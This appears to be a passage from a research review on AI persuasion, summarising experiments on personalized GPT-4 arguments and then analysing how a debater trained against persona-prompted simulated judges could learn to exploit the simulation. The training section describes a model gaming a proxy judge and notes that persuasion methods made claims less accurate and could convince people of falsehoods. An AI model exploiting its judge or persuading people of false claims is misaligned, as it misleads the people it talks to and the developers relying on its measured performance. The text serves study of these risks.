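A debater gains from knowing a person's traits only if tailored arguments persuade that person better than general ones. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that tailored arguments were more persuasive. In their experiment, 900 people each debated a social or political proposition for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.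 Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that participants would end up closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from a human opponent (+22%, p = .30). People given the same information did no better than people without it.

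The paper originally reported that personalized GPT-4 was also significantly more persuasive than plain GPT-4 (p = .04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected difference is +48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = .07), so the experiment doesn't settle whether personalization makes GPT-4 more persuasive. Personalized GPT-4 was also not significantly more persuasive than people on the topics where opinions were strongest (p = .14), which matter most for simulating committed judges.

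Larger experiments suggest a small benefit from personalization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Giving the models information about the person added 0.43 percentage points to the change in agreement, and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. Prompting the models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

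Other studies have mixed results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) lists several null results, including one from *Tailored Truths* (2025), in which Timm and colleagues had people debate GPT-4o mini. In its own two experiments on charity appeals, personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one, and messages tailored to the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. Debaters who rely on a stereotype particularly risk this, because their arguments will be wrongly tailored for anyone who doesn't share their group's typical views.

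Facts seem to matter more than tailoring. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems changed people's views by 4.1 points more than elite debaters who had trained against the AI. The difference disappeared when they limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, so the advantage came largely from how much information the AI could supply.

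### Training a debater on a simulated judge

A debater trained with a reward whenever a persona-prompted judge accepts its argument will learn what persuades the simulation. If the simulation responds as the real person does, the debater will also learn to persuade that person. But *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that simulated people responded less than real people did to new material, and more to appeals to expertise and to replies that echoed their own words.

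An invented example shows what could follow. A debater can use one of three arguments on a vaccine skeptic:

| Argument | Persuades the simulation | Persuades the person |
|---|---|---|
| Presents trial data she has not seen | 30% | 45% |
| Repeats her own doubts, then draws a different conclusion | 60% | 30% |
| Quotes a famous doctor | 50% | 25% |

Training would teach the debater to use the second argument. The developer would expect it to persuade 60% of skeptics, but it would persuade only 30% of real ones, while the trial data would have persuaded 45%. The arguments that do best in training will tend to be those whose effect the simulation overestimates most.

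Under simple assumptions, one can calculate the loss. If r is the correlation across arguments between their effects on the simulation and on the person, and both effects follow a bell curve, then, in standard deviations:

average gain with the person = r × average gain with the simulation

Choosing the best of 12 arguments gives an average gain of 1.63 standard deviations with the simulation, but only about 0.8 with the person if r = 0.5 and about 0.3 if r = 0.2. Longer training is riskier because the debater can come up with arguments unlike those used to measure r, and for these r may be lower or even negative. Timoneda cites a 2023 result by Gao and colleagues that optimizing a model against a stand-in for human judgment improves its answers only up to a point and then makes them worse.

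Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters or use human judges, so their results can't show how much of this would happen with trained debaters or human judges. The nearest test comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how much each reply would change the person's view. The persuading models then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With new participants, this made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

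The gains carried over to people, probably because the predictor had learned from people's actual changes of mind. A persona prompt describes someone to a model but includes no record of how that person reacts to arguments. The persuaders also had no opponent to correct them, and the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

A direct test would train one debater on persona-prompted skeptics and another on default judges, then have each debate the same claims against an opponent before real skeptics. If the first debater won much more often before simulated skeptics than before real ones, it would have learned to exploit the simulation. The researchers would also need to record how often the real skeptics reached the correct verdict, since a debater could persuade them of something false.
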